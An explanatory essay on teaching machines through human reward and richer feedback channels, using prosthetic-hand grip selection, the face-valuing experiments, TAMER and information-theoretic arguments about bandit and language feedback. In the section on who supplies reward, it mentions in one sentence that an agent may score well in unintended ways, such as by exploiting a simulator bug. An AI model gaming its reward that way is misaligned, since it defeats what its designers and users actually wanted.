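# Teaching machines by reward alone, and the richer ways people can tell them what they want

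## Teaching a machine by reward, and the other ways people convey what they want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, called a reward, and changes its behaviour to earn higher rewards. A computer program usually calculates the reward, but a person can also supply it by pressing a key, moving a slider or answering "yes" or "no", much as one trains a dog. The person doesn't need to know how to program or even be able to do the task. But a reward is only a score for one attempt and doesn't show what would have been better, so the person may have to give a great many.

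Modern motorised prosthetic hands can form several grips, and the wearer has to select the right one for each object. In *Development and validation of the coffee task*, Lee, Vaskov and colleagues (2024) had eleven people without limb loss make a cup of coffee with such a hand mounted below their own. They used a fist for the cup, a pinch for the coffee pod and sugar packet, and a pointing finger for the start button, which are among the most common of the 11 grips and postures that prosthesis users report in daily life. Participants selected each grip through muscle signals, such as two or three quick bursts in the forearm, and averaged about eight errors over the task's five steps. Regular wearers seem to avoid switching grips. *Upper limb prostheses*, a review of current devices, describes switching as slow and unintuitive, and *Using eye tracking to assess learning of a multifunction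 prosthetic hand* reports its clinicians' observation that patients tend to settle on one or two grips, though the study itself had only three subjects.

A hand that chose the grip itself would spare them this. *Bring Your Own Grasp Generator* (Stracquadanio, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that partly does this. A camera in the hand reconstructs the object's shape, and the software tracks the approaching hand and picks a grasp to suit what the user seems to intend. But shape and movement may not be enough to determine the right grip. One person takes a mug by the handle, another round the body, and the same person may do either depending on whether the mug is full, so the hand has to learn these preferences from its owner.

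### Agents, policies and value

The agent is the machine that chooses actions and can change how it chooses them, which here is the hand's controller. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. "For a mug, make a fist" is a policy, and so is "for a mug, make a fist nine times in ten". An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and an outcome is one of the distinguishable ways the episode can end, such as a fist round the mug or a pinch on its handle. The owner wants one or a few of these outcomes.

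Rewards can arrive at any step of an episode, and the agent tries to make their sum large, usually with a lower weight on rewards that come later. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, who studied this very problem of grip selection with a simulated hand, give the standard formula:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here *t* is the step number, and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*. The discount factor γ ranges from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where all future rewards count equally.

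Suppose an episode has two steps, in which the hand forms a grip and then closes on the object. The owner gives no reward after the first step. After the second, they give +1 if the grip was the one they wanted and −1 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, a good attempt is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a bad one −0.9.

The agent cannot know in advance which it will be, so it needs a value function, which gives the future reward it can expect, on average, from a given situation under a given policy. Suppose the owner wants a fist for eight mugs in ten and a pinch for the rest. Making a fist then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.54, and pinching has one of −0.54. When a mug appears, a controller that tosses a coin between the two has a value of 0, and one that always makes a fist has a value of 0.54. Nobody tells the controller these proportions, so it has to estimate the values from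 the rewards it receives. Much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to do this.

In this example the reward comes once, at the end. Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives at most once per episode. The agent must then learn which of its earlier actions led to the reward, which is easy with two steps but can be very hard with two thousand.

### Who supplies the reward

For most of the field's history, a programmer decided what to reward by writing a reward function, a formula that turns the current situation into a number. Games made this convenient because, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out, Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner. For other tasks, the programmer has to invent the formula, and an agent may score well in a way nobody intended, such as by exploiting a bug in the simulator.

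A second source, now central to training language models, is an automatic check. The model produces an answer, and a program tests whether the answer matches a known solution or whether the computer code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the check returns the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost. This source overlaps with the first, since somebody has to write the check, but a check needs only a way to recognise success, not a formula for progress towards it. Automatic checks have limits even on tasks with checkable answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained purely on rule-based rewards, came to mix languages in its answers. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added later stages of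 training on examples and on preferences.

The third source is a person who watches the agent and grades it. This human-generated reward matters most where no program can tell success from failure. Leike and colleagues argue that this is normal outside games, because the goal of a real task is available only through the user's intentions. With the prosthetic hand, for example, a sensor can detect that the mug slipped, but not that the hand held it firmly in a grip the owner did not want.

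Instead of grading every attempt an agent makes, people can use a reward model, a program that learns from their judgements to predict the reward they would give. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes how similar this is to training with an automatic check. Both methods push the language model towards answers with a higher expected score, and the main difference is whether that score comes from a reward model or a verification program.

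### What people do with a reward button

The idea of training machines by human reward came from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called rewarding closer and closer approximations to a desired behaviour "shaping". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes early machine versions, including a robotic dog and a simulated one that people taught with a dog trainer's clicker, and Cobot, a program that adapted to the approval and disapproval of people in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. Several such systems fed a person's numerical feedback straight into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if it were a game score.

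Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, doubted that people would give rewards the way a game score does, and observed 18 people trying to teach Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. All but one succeeded. Participants could teach her only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object, but the algorithm ignored the object because the experimenters wanted to see what people would try to say.

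Many participants used rewards to guide Sophie's next action. Eight gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the thing Sophie had just used. Stronger evidence is that 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. They couldn't have been rewarding a completed step, so they must have meant "pick this up next". The interface may have encouraged this, since clicking on an object is a natural way to point. But the instructions had described the rewards as feedback, and the algorithm could only treat them that way, so it processed a hint about the next action as an evaluation of the current situation.

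The rewards differed from a game score in other ways too. On average, 69.8% of them were positive, and they were already mostly positive in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing anything right. People also gave more rewards per action as training went on, once they saw that their teaching worked, although early rewards help the algorithm most.

Thomaz and Breazeal took this further in a 2008 article, *Teachable robots*, which MacQuarrie (2012) summarises. When they gave users a separate way to guide the next action, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. When Sophie could visibly undo a mistake after a negative reward, users felt less ignored and she learned faster. A further version let people reward Sophie herself as well as the state of the kitchen, and the surplus of positive rewards evened out, which suggests that part of it had been encouragement people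 had no other way to give. Sophie's kitchen has only about 10,000 states, but 39% is a sizeable gain, and it came just from letting people give separately the guidance and feedback they were already trying to give with one slider.

Knox and Stone addressed the mismatch by changing the algorithm. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action, rather than adding up rewards over the future. In the formula above, this means setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone's reason is that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences, so a "good" for the fist grip takes into account that the mug will soon be in the air. At each step, the program takes the action with the highest predicted reward in the current situation. If the trainer then presses a key, the program adjusts its prediction by a fraction of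 the error. If the trainer does nothing, the program leaves its prediction unchanged, since the trainer may only have looked away.

People are also slow to respond. TAMER assumes that nobody reacts in under a fifth of a second, and when actions come faster than people can grade them, it spreads the credit from each key press over the last few actions.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Among programs that learned game by game without human help, the best cleared 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. A genetic algorithm, which tries out whole policies and breeds from the best, eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and had learned nothing by the 500th. Agents trained by human reward therefore learned quickly but stayed far below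 the genetic algorithm's eventual score. Most trainers stopped after five games because they did not think they could teach the agent to play any better. In a second task, where a simulated car has to rock its way out of a valley, TAMER led for about five episodes before a well-tuned standard algorithm caught up. Trainers with no background in computer science did as well as the others.

TAMER can handle late rewards but not early ones. If the owner of a prosthetic hand presses "good" to encourage a pinch they hope is coming, TAMER will credit the fist the hand is making now. Sophie's players often gave early rewards like this.

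TAMER's predictor is a small precursor of the reward models that developers later trained for chatbots. By then, people usually gave feedback by choosing between two answers rather than by grading. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), such choices have become so common that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from preferences.

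### Other channels

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and found a much wider range of ways in which people can tell a machine what they want. Any such route by which information about a person's wishes reaches the agent is a channel. Besides reward, six matter here:

- In a comparison, the owner of the hand sees two grasps and picks the better one.
- A correction alters what the machine is doing, as when someone pushes a robot's arm onto another path or, in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), moves the objects around it.
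- In a demonstration, a person performs the task, or steers the machine through it, and the machine learns to copy.
- An unprompted signal is a frown, a glance or some other behaviour that reveals a judgement although nobody produced it as a rating; Veeriah and colleagues let their simulated hand learn from the user's face.
- Words can name the fault and the remedy together: "not like that, take it by the handle".
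- An answer to a question comes when the machine asks first, for instance whether this mug is full.

Designers can combine several of these kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) infers a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop. Its simplest test worlds use one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, which suggests how different these kinds of feedback are.

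There are still decent reasons to use reward. Knox and Stone observe that some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, are too hard to demonstrate, and that trainers often know an attempt went badly without knowing why, which makes it difficult to give advice. Leike and colleagues base their programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. However, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that button presses and similar ratings demand a lot of attention and interrupt the interaction. Someone making coffee with a prosthetic hand, for example, needs that attention for the task.

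The amount of work a person must do depends on how many outcomes are possible. If the hand has two grips, "no" to the fist means the pinch, so the owner is done with that object after one press, but if it has eleven, ten possibilities remain. The guessing may start again with the next object unless the hand can use what it learned from the last one. The questions to answer are how fast the number of rewards a person must give rises with the number of possible outcomes, and whether a person who can also frown, point, explain or answer a question needs to give far fewer.

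## An experiment in which button presses stopped being enough

In 2016 Veeriah and colleagues tested a small version of both questions with their simulated hand. They compared an agent that learned only from a button with one that could also watch the user's face, a method they called face valuing. The first author, Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah, extended the work in a master's thesis, *Beyond Clever Hans* (2017), and concluded that telling a machine what you want through reward alone does not scale when a task has many possible outcomes. The button-only agent did have serious trouble, but much of it came from what the agent could observe rather than from the button.

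### The task

A simulated arm has *n* grips and must grasp one of *m* objects in each episode. It starts at a "grip-changing station", the only place where it can change its grip. The agent picks a grip, moves ten steps towards the object and grasps it, so a perfect episode takes 11 steps. The user decides which grips are right for each object, and the agent has to learn this.

The user has one button, which gives the agent a reward of −5 and forces it back to the station. Every other step earns 0, including a successful grasp. Veeriah and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, so an agent's total reward is −5 times the number of presses. An agent that stood at the station forever would therefore earn 0, the same as one that grasped the object correctly at once, unless the user lost patience and pressed the button. The user was told to press it whenever the agent was not behaving as they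 expected.

The agent acts ten times a second, so a perfect episode lasts just over one second. If Knox and Stone are right that nobody reacts in under a fifth of a second, the arm has moved at least two steps before the user can respond. But the agent can repeat an action for many steps, which gives the user time to react.

Both agents learned by the same algorithm, Sarsa(λ), and the user could press the same button for either. They differed in what they observed. The button-only agent received two labels, one for its current grip and one for the object. Each label was a row of zeros with a single 1, so with eight grips and eight objects the input was 16 digits plus a constant. The face-valuing agent received only an image of the user's face, with no information about the object or its own current grip.

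### How a face becomes a forecast

In each webcam image, a standard program marks 68 points on the user's face. The agent rescales them so that the face's position and size in the picture make little difference, and keeps the 23 points that trace the eyebrows and mouth.

It then uses a technique called tile coding to turn each point's position into a set of yes-or-no features. For example, a grid of 10 by 10 squares covers the area where the left corner of the mouth can be. The point falls in exactly one square, whose feature is "yes" while the rest are "no". The agent uses four overlapping grids for each point, so two similar positions share some squares but not necessarily all. The 23 points together have 23 × 4 × 100 = 9,200 squares, of which 92 are occupied at any moment.

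For each action, every square has a weight, and the predicted future reward for the action is the sum of the weights of the occupied squares, plus a constant. Learning consists of adjusting these weights. Sarsa takes its name from the sequence it uses for this: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each step it calculates an error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, q(S', A') - q(S, A)$$

Here *q(S, A)* is the reward the agent predicted when it saw face *S* and took action *A*, *R* is the reward that followed, and *q(S′, A′)* is its prediction for the next face and action. The agent adjusts the weights that produced the old prediction by a fraction of the error. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction also applies to the weights it used on earlier steps.

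Suppose all the weights start at zero, λ is 0, and the arm steps forward with the wrong grip while the user frowns. The user presses the button, so the error is −5 + 0 − 0 = −5. If the agent corrects half of it, stepping forward at a frown now has a value of −2.5. Later the arm steps forward while the user's face is neutral, the user starts to frown, and the arm steps forward again. The user has not pressed the button yet, but the error for the first of these two steps is 0 − 2.5 − 0 = −2.5, so stepping forward at a neutral face loses value too. When the arm steps forward at a smile, no press follows and the value stays at 0. The agent therefore learns to move forward when the user smiles and to do something else, such as change its grip, when the user doesn't.

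All the reward still comes from the button, and the user's face helps the agent predict when a press is coming. Nobody has to tell the agent that a smile means approval. Veeriah and colleagues asked only for simple, repeatable expressions that the agent could tell apart, so raising the eyebrows at a good grip would presumably have worked just as well.

### Results

The first experiment varied the number of grips and the number of objects. According to the thesis, each was set to two, four or eight, which makes nine combinations. Each run lasted 15 episodes, and Veeriah and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

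With two grips, the button-only agent did better because it had few pairings to learn, whereas the face-valuing agent first had to learn what the user's expressions meant. With more grips and objects, the face-valuing agent did better. It finished in fewer steps in most settings and also needed fewer presses in the difficult ones.

The second experiment used five grips and a new object in every episode. Over 15 episodes, the user pressed the button an average of 623.6 times for the button-only agent (about 42 per episode) and 137.4 times for the face-valuing agent (about 9 per episode).

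These numbers come from five runs with one well-trained user, who was told to be as expressive as possible, so they can't show how the method would work for anyone else. The user did not know which agent was running, which is a strength of the design, although an agent that pauses for a smile may be easy to recognise.

The thesis partly answers this. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah reports a version of the experiments with slower, 0.3-second steps and a penalty of −1 per press. This time the face-valuing agent adapted quickly in all nine settings, so the button's advantage with two grips may have depended on details such as the arm's speed. He also tested a modified face-valuing agent with five people who had never used the system. One part of this agent learned to predict reward from the face, and another chose actions using only that prediction. With a new object in every episode, these people also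 completed the task sooner with the face-valuing agent than with the button-only one (p = 0.02), but the thesis reports only the time they took, not how often they pressed the button.

Telling people to be expressive may matter more than the training. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used a program to predict from museum visitors' faces whether they were pressing a "good" or a "bad" key. It was right 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers had told visitors to use their expressions, and to 78% when the visitors were also competing with one another.

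### Fewer presses, but no less watching

Veeriah and colleagues report that the face-valuing agent learned to switch grips at the station until the user looked pleased, and then move forward. Given what it could observe, it could hardly have done anything else. It never learned that this user takes a mug with a fist, so it would go through the grips again every time the same mug came up. The user has to watch every grasp and keep reacting until the right grip comes up.

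The thesis takes its title from a horse that worked in much the same way. Clever Hans, whose owner began showing him in public in 1891, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. People grew tense as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when he reached it, which was his cue to stop. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah argues that face valuing goes further, because the agent learns to predict how satisfied the user is and not just when to stop. That is true of the method, but in the grip task the agent had not learned the user's preferences.

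There is still a good argument for building an agent this way, because preferences change. An agent that has learned to use a fist grip for mugs will be wrong when the mug is full, whereas the face-valuing agent responds to the user's current expression and needs no retraining. What it has learned about the user's face could also carry over to a different task or even a different machine, since people presumably frown the same way at a prosthetic hand and at a car. The face-valuing agent also completed the new-object task faster than the button-only agent, so in that comparison the user spent less time watching and less effort pressing buttons.

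But it is better to compare a prosthetic hand with an agent that has learned its owner's preferences, which would need neither presses nor smiles for most objects. Compared with that agent, face valuing replaces an occasional deliberate signal with a constant, easier one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much attention supervising every grasp takes, which a count of button presses doesn't measure.

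The person's face gives the agent much the same information as the button, which is whether this grip will do, but it does so before the arm starts moving and without a key press. It doesn't show which of the other grips to try.

### What held the button-only agent back

In the second experiment, every object came with a label the button-only agent had never seen. The labels were arbitrary, so the labels for two mugs of the same size were no more alike than those for a mug and a coin, and whatever the agent had learned about one object was useless for the next. According to the thesis, the agent could not learn the user's preferences here and could only try each grip. Yet the task may well have had a pattern to learn. In the illustration by Veeriah and colleagues, the right grip is the one as wide as the object. An agent that could measure widths might have learned that rule from a few objects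 and applied it to the others.

The labels still don't explain why the button-only agent needed 42 presses per episode. Suppose that one of the five grips is right and that the user presses once each time the arm sets off with a wrong one. A program could try the grips in random order, never repeating one the user had rejected, and draw between zero and four presses per object. That averages two per object, or about 30 over the 15 episodes. The program would need only about a twentieth of the presses that the button-only agent did, even though it carries nothing over from one object to the next. Even the face-valuing agent used more than four times as many presses as the program would, although some of those taught it what the user's expressions meant. The real user may also have pressed for other faults, such as dawdling, or more than once for the same mistake, but this would have to happen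 a lot to account for the gap.

A likely reason is the way the agent combined its two labels. In the linear form of Sarsa that the thesis describes, the value of an action is a weighted sum of what the agent observes. If each action has its own weights, as is usual, the value of moving forward is one number for the grip, plus one for the object, plus a constant. This sum cannot represent whether the grip and the object match.

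Take a fist, which suits a cup, and a pinch, which suits a sugar packet. Moving forward should be worth 0 for the two right pairings and −5 for the two wrong ones. Write *f* and *p* for the weights of the grips, *c* and *s* for those of the objects, and *k* for the constant. The two right pairings have a combined value of

$$(f + c + k) + (p + s + k)$$

and the two wrong ones

$$(f + s + k) + (p + c + k)$$

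These are equal whatever the weights, but they should be 0 and −10. If all four pairings are equally common, the agent's best approximation is to value each at −2.5, so it can't use these values to decide when to go.

Choosing a grip is also an action with its own weights, so some set of weights would make the agent behave correctly with familiar objects. For example, "choose the fist" can have a high value for a cup and a low one for a sugar packet. This is presumably how the agent coped in the small settings. But the user presses the button while the arm is moving, so the agent assigns much of the blame to moving forward, both with that grip, whatever the object, and to that object, whatever the grip. A fist that was wrong for the last object then starts at a disadvantage with the next one, where it may be right. Giving each pair of grip and object its own weight would solve this problem,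 but it would not help the agent predict anything about a new object.

Veeriah and colleagues' two agents differed in whether they could see the face and whether they could see the task, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) came closer to separating them. It used the same kind of task, with four grips and two sizes of object, but replaced facial expressions with a thumbs up or down detected by a hand-tracking sensor. All three agents learned from a button and knew their current grip. One also knew the object's size, another saw the user's thumb instead, and the third saw neither.

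The agent that knew the object's size and the one that saw the thumb needed about the same number of presses, roughly half as many as the agent with neither. The size-aware agent also took the fewest steps and needed no human input once trained. Alonso suggests that the least informed agent did badly because it had only the reward channel to learn from. But the size-aware agent also had only that channel, along with a view of the object. The experiment is tiny, with three runs of 15 episodes per agent, and it used just two sizes, so it doesn't test new objects. Still, it suggests that letting an agent see what it is picking up can save as many presses as letting it see what the user thinks.

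So the button accounts for only a small part of the failure. When nothing about an object indicates which of five grips is right, the agent can need up to four presses however well it learns. Most of the other 38 or so presses per episode came from the agent's inability to recognise similar objects or properly represent a match, and a better learner would avoid them.

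## Why one verdict per attempt falls behind as the possible outcomes multiply

For the owner of a five-grip hand, pressing up to four times for each unfamiliar object is only a nuisance, but the number of presses rises with the number of possible outcomes.

Suppose an episode can end in *N* equally likely ways and the owner wants only one. In each episode the agent tries one outcome, and the owner says only whether it was right. An agent that never repeats a rejected outcome is equally likely to succeed on any attempt from the first to the *N*th, so it needs (*N* + 1)/2 attempts on average. An agent that guesses at random each time needs *N* on average.

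When there are many possible outcomes, naming the right one takes much less than finding it by trial and error. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit cuts the possibilities in half. The owner therefore needs log₂ *N* bits, the number of times you halve *N* to reach 1. Doubling *N* adds only one bit but roughly doubles the average number of attempts. With four outcomes, the owner needs 2 bits, against an average of 2.5 attempts. With 1,024 outcomes, the owner needs 10 bits, against 512.5 attempts.

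The search is hardest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the agent already gives one of four grips a 70% chance and the others 10% each, it lacks only 1.36 bits of information about which is right, and trying the most likely grip first takes 1.6 attempts on average instead of 2.5. Prior knowledge can shorten the search a great deal, and the figures above are for an agent with none.

### How much a verdict can carry

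An event that had probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits when it happens. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and something that was certain to happen carries none. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then "right" carries log₂(1/*p*) bits and "wrong" carries log₂(1/(1 − *p*)). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average information in a verdict:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

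This is 1 bit when *p* is a half, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can carry, and 0.81 bits when *p* is a quarter. At *p* = 1/1,024, a "right" would carry the full 10 bits, but it is so rare that it adds only 10/1,024, or 0.0098 bits, to the average. "Wrong" is almost certain, so it carries only about 0.0014 bits. The average is therefore about 0.011 bits. Estimates of how little a language model learns from each graded answer are based on the same formula.

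On average, the verdicts together carry exactly the information needed to identify the right outcome. With four outcomes, the first verdict carries 0.81 bits. Three times in four the agent needs a second, which carries 0.92 bits because three possibilities remain, and half the time it needs a third, which carries 1 bit because two remain. The average total is 0.81 + ¾ × 0.92 + ½ × 1 = 2 bits. With 1,024 outcomes the average total is 10 bits, but each verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit until the agent has eliminated all but about 77 outcomes.

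### Ten questions instead of five hundred

Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find one outcome among 1,024, so one-bit answers alone don't explain why one verdict per attempt falls behind. If the outcomes are numbered from 0 to 1,023 and each number is written as ten binary digits, the agent can ask whether the first digit is a 1, then the second, and so on. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining outcomes and so provides a full bit of information.

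The owner could give these answers with the same button. Judging an attempt only tests whether it is exactly the right one, which splits the possibilities into 1 and 1,023, whereas a question about a digit splits them into 512 and 512. The search is therefore slow only when each answer carries at most one bit and the person judges only whole attempts.

Some tasks let the agent escape the second of these. Suppose the 1,024 outcomes are combinations of ten two-way choices, such as whether to approach the mug from the left or the right. If the owner judges each choice as the hand makes it, ten verdicts are enough to identify the right combination. A single number at the end can also work if it gives partial credit, such as the number of correct choices. The agent can then change one choice per attempt, see whether the reward goes up or down, and get everything right by its eleventh attempt at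 the latest. So not every reward makes learning slow, as all-or-nothing rewards do. But partial credit requires someone who can judge the parts, and a person often knows only that the result is wrong.

Theorists have asked more generally when a score for a whole attempt is as useful as a score for every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that learning from the total has no inherent statistical disadvantage if the data cover the possibilities well. If the total includes partial credit for each of ten choices, a fairly small but varied record of past attempts would be enough. With an all-or-nothing verdict, the record would have to include the one successful combination, which is hard to find. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that has to gather its own attempts. It proves that the two kinds of reward are equivalent under certain conditions,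 but that an agent rewarded only at the end faces a fundamentally harder task in other problems.

### Many objects, and rules that link them

A prosthetic hand has to learn a table of its owner's preferences, with one right grip for each object. If there are *m* objects and *n* grips, and the preferences are unrelated, there are *n*<sup>*m*</sup> possible tables. Naming the right one takes *m* log₂ *n* bits, and finding it by trial takes *m*(*n* + 1)/2 attempts on average. For 100 objects and eleven grips, naming it takes 346 bits, while finding it by trial takes an average of 600 attempts, 500 of which the owner rejects.

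Real preferences usually follow some pattern. Suppose the eleven grips run from narrow to wide, the objects all differ in width, and the owner never wants a narrower grip for a wider object. The agent then has to learn only where the owner switches from each grip to the next. There are about 4.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to place these ten cut-offs, compared with about 10<sup>104</sup> possible tables if the preferences were unrelated, so the agent needs 45 bits of information instead of 346.

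An agent can exploit this with a button alone. It keeps a list of every rule that fits the owner's feedback so far, and for each new object it uses the grip that the largest number of those rules give. When the owner rejects a grip, the agent removes every rule that gave it. With eleven possible grips, at least one eleventh of the rules must give the most common one, so each rejection shortens the list by at least that fraction, and the owner can never reject more than 330 grips. If the owner also names the right grip after each mistake, the agent can remove every rule that gave a different one. That leaves at most half the list, so the agent makes no more than 45 mistakes.

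| 100 objects, 11 grips | Unrelated preferences | Wider grips for wider objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to name the table | 346 | 45 |
| Mistakes, at most, if the owner names the right grip | 100 | 45 |
| Mistakes, at most, if the owner only rejects | 1,000 | 330 |

Having the rule and being told the grip each help, with or without the other. The agents in Veeriah and colleagues' experiment had neither advantage, because arbitrary labels hid the objects' widths and the owner could not name a grip.

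Learning theorists call a bare right-or-wrong verdict bandit feedback. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) points out that a system learning from a human rater's verdicts gets essentially this kind of feedback. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) proved that if one of the rules under consideration fits perfectly, a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs to make at most 8·|*Y*|·log|*Y*| times as many mistakes as one shown the right answer, where |*Y*| is the number of possible answers. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) reduced this factor to a constant times |*Y*| and showed that no better general limit is possible.

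For the hand, |*Y*| is the number of grips, so if a person only rejects grips, the penalty is moderate, roughly eleven at worst, however many objects there are. The penalty becomes enormous when the answer is a long sequence of choices, because |*Y*| is then the number of possible sequences.

### Saying where the mistake is

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a case, in which an agent has to find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with a set *S* of options for each step. The paper's example is a mathematical argument, but a combination lock works the same way. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. With six steps and ten options for each, there are a million possible solutions.

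Xu and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback. The second and third columns below give their measure of difficulty, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives the average number of attempts a sensible agent would need, including the successful one.

| Feedback after each attempt | Order of difficulty | With 10 options and 6 steps | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | \|*S*\|<sup>*L*</sup> | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |
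| Which step is the first wrong one | \|*S*\| × *L* | 60 | 28 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | *L* | 6 | 6.4 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 | 2 |

If the agent is told which step went wrong first, it can keep the earlier steps and change only that one. With six steps and ten options at each, it tries an average of 4.5 wrong options per step, which makes 27 failures and one success, or 28 attempts. If the person also supplies the correction, the number of options no longer matters because the agent doesn't have to search through them.

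The largest improvement, from about 500,000 attempts to 28, comes from a comment that carries little information. A random first attempt goes wrong at step 1 nine times in ten, so the agent usually hears what it expected, and the comment carries about half a bit on average. That is still about 24,000 times as much as a verdict on the whole attempt carries. A yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn would give the agent the same information, so the gain comes more from judging individual steps than from using language. A correction is different because the person supplies an answer that the agent would otherwise have to find.

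In a similar example to the search among 1,024 outcomes, the paper considers a hidden string of *L* zeros and ones. An agent that learns only whether its whole string is right may need on the order of 2<sup>*L*</sup> attempts, but one that learns which digits are right can work out the solution after a single attempt.

### Hypotheses and the verifier

To compare such different kinds of feedback, Xu and colleagues describe them all using hypotheses. A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem completely enough to determine the reward and the feedback for any action. For the hand, one might be "this owner takes full mugs by the handle and empty ones round the body, and comments on the first thing that looks wrong". The agent sees only the feedback, not the reward, and has to use it to work out which hypotheses could be true.

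It does this with a verifier, which takes an action, the comment on that action and a hypothesis, and gives a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0 if the comment is consistent with the hypothesis. A hypothesis that has drawn no penalty so far hasn't been contradicted, but it could still be false.

Suppose an agent bets that a coin will land heads, and its hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the feedback is "match", the verifier penalises only the hypothesis of 0, which made heads impossible. A comment such as "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" could also count against 0.5. Both comments report whether the bet succeeded, but the longer one can eliminate more hypotheses.

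The measure in the table, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions whose rewards are each still open when the agent takes them. An action's reward is open if two hypotheses both fit all the comments so far but disagree about that reward. The measure extends the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that observe rewards.

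In the search among *N* outcomes with a right-or-wrong verdict, suppose the agent tries the first outcome and fails. The hypotheses "it is the second" and "it is the third" both fit the evidence but predict different verdicts on the second. The same happens after every failure until only one outcome remains, so the dimension is *N* − 1. If the person instead shows the right outcome after the first attempt, all the remaining hypotheses make the same predictions, and the dimension is 1.

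The formal version allows for noise and small disagreements. Let η and η′ be hypotheses, *r*<sub>η</sub>(*a*) the reward for action *a* under η, and *f*<sub>η</sub>(*a*) the distribution of comments it would draw. The verifier's penalty is ℓ(*a*, *o*, η), where *o* is the comment. An action *a* is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub> if every pair of hypotheses that satisfies

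$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le \varepsilon^2$$

also satisfies

$$|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\varepsilon$$

The sum measures how badly η fits comments that come from η′. The first term is the average penalty for η, and the second is the lowest average penalty for any hypothesis on the same comments. The first condition is that the sum is small, which means a learner can't tell η from η′ by the comments. The second condition is that η and η′ assign nearly the same reward to *a*. If some pair meets the first condition but not the second, *a* is ε-transfer independent of the earlier actions. The ε-transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ of at least ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

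In the proofs for the last two rows of the table, the printed penalties are high where a hypothesis agrees with the feedback and low where it doesn't. This looks like a mistake, and reversing the penalties gives the stated results.

### When comments are no harder to learn from than reward

Xu and colleagues prove that feedback is no harder to learn from than reward if it separates hypotheses at least as well. Whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, the feedback on that action must let the verifier tell them apart by an amount that grows with the square of the difference in reward. The transfer eluder dimension, with the penalties suitably scaled, is then at most the ordinary eluder dimension for the same problem. Feedback such as "Wrong, because the mug is full" meets the condition because it includes the verdict, but "Interesting choice" may not.

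The result rests on three assumptions. First, the agent can calculate rewards from any hypothesis, and its set of hypotheses includes the true one. Second, it has a verifier. Third, the feedback is unbiased, which means that no hypothesis has a lower average penalty than the true one across all the comments the person might make. Occasional misreadings are harmless if they average out, but an owner who always calls a bad grip "fine" out of politeness can mislead the agent permanently.

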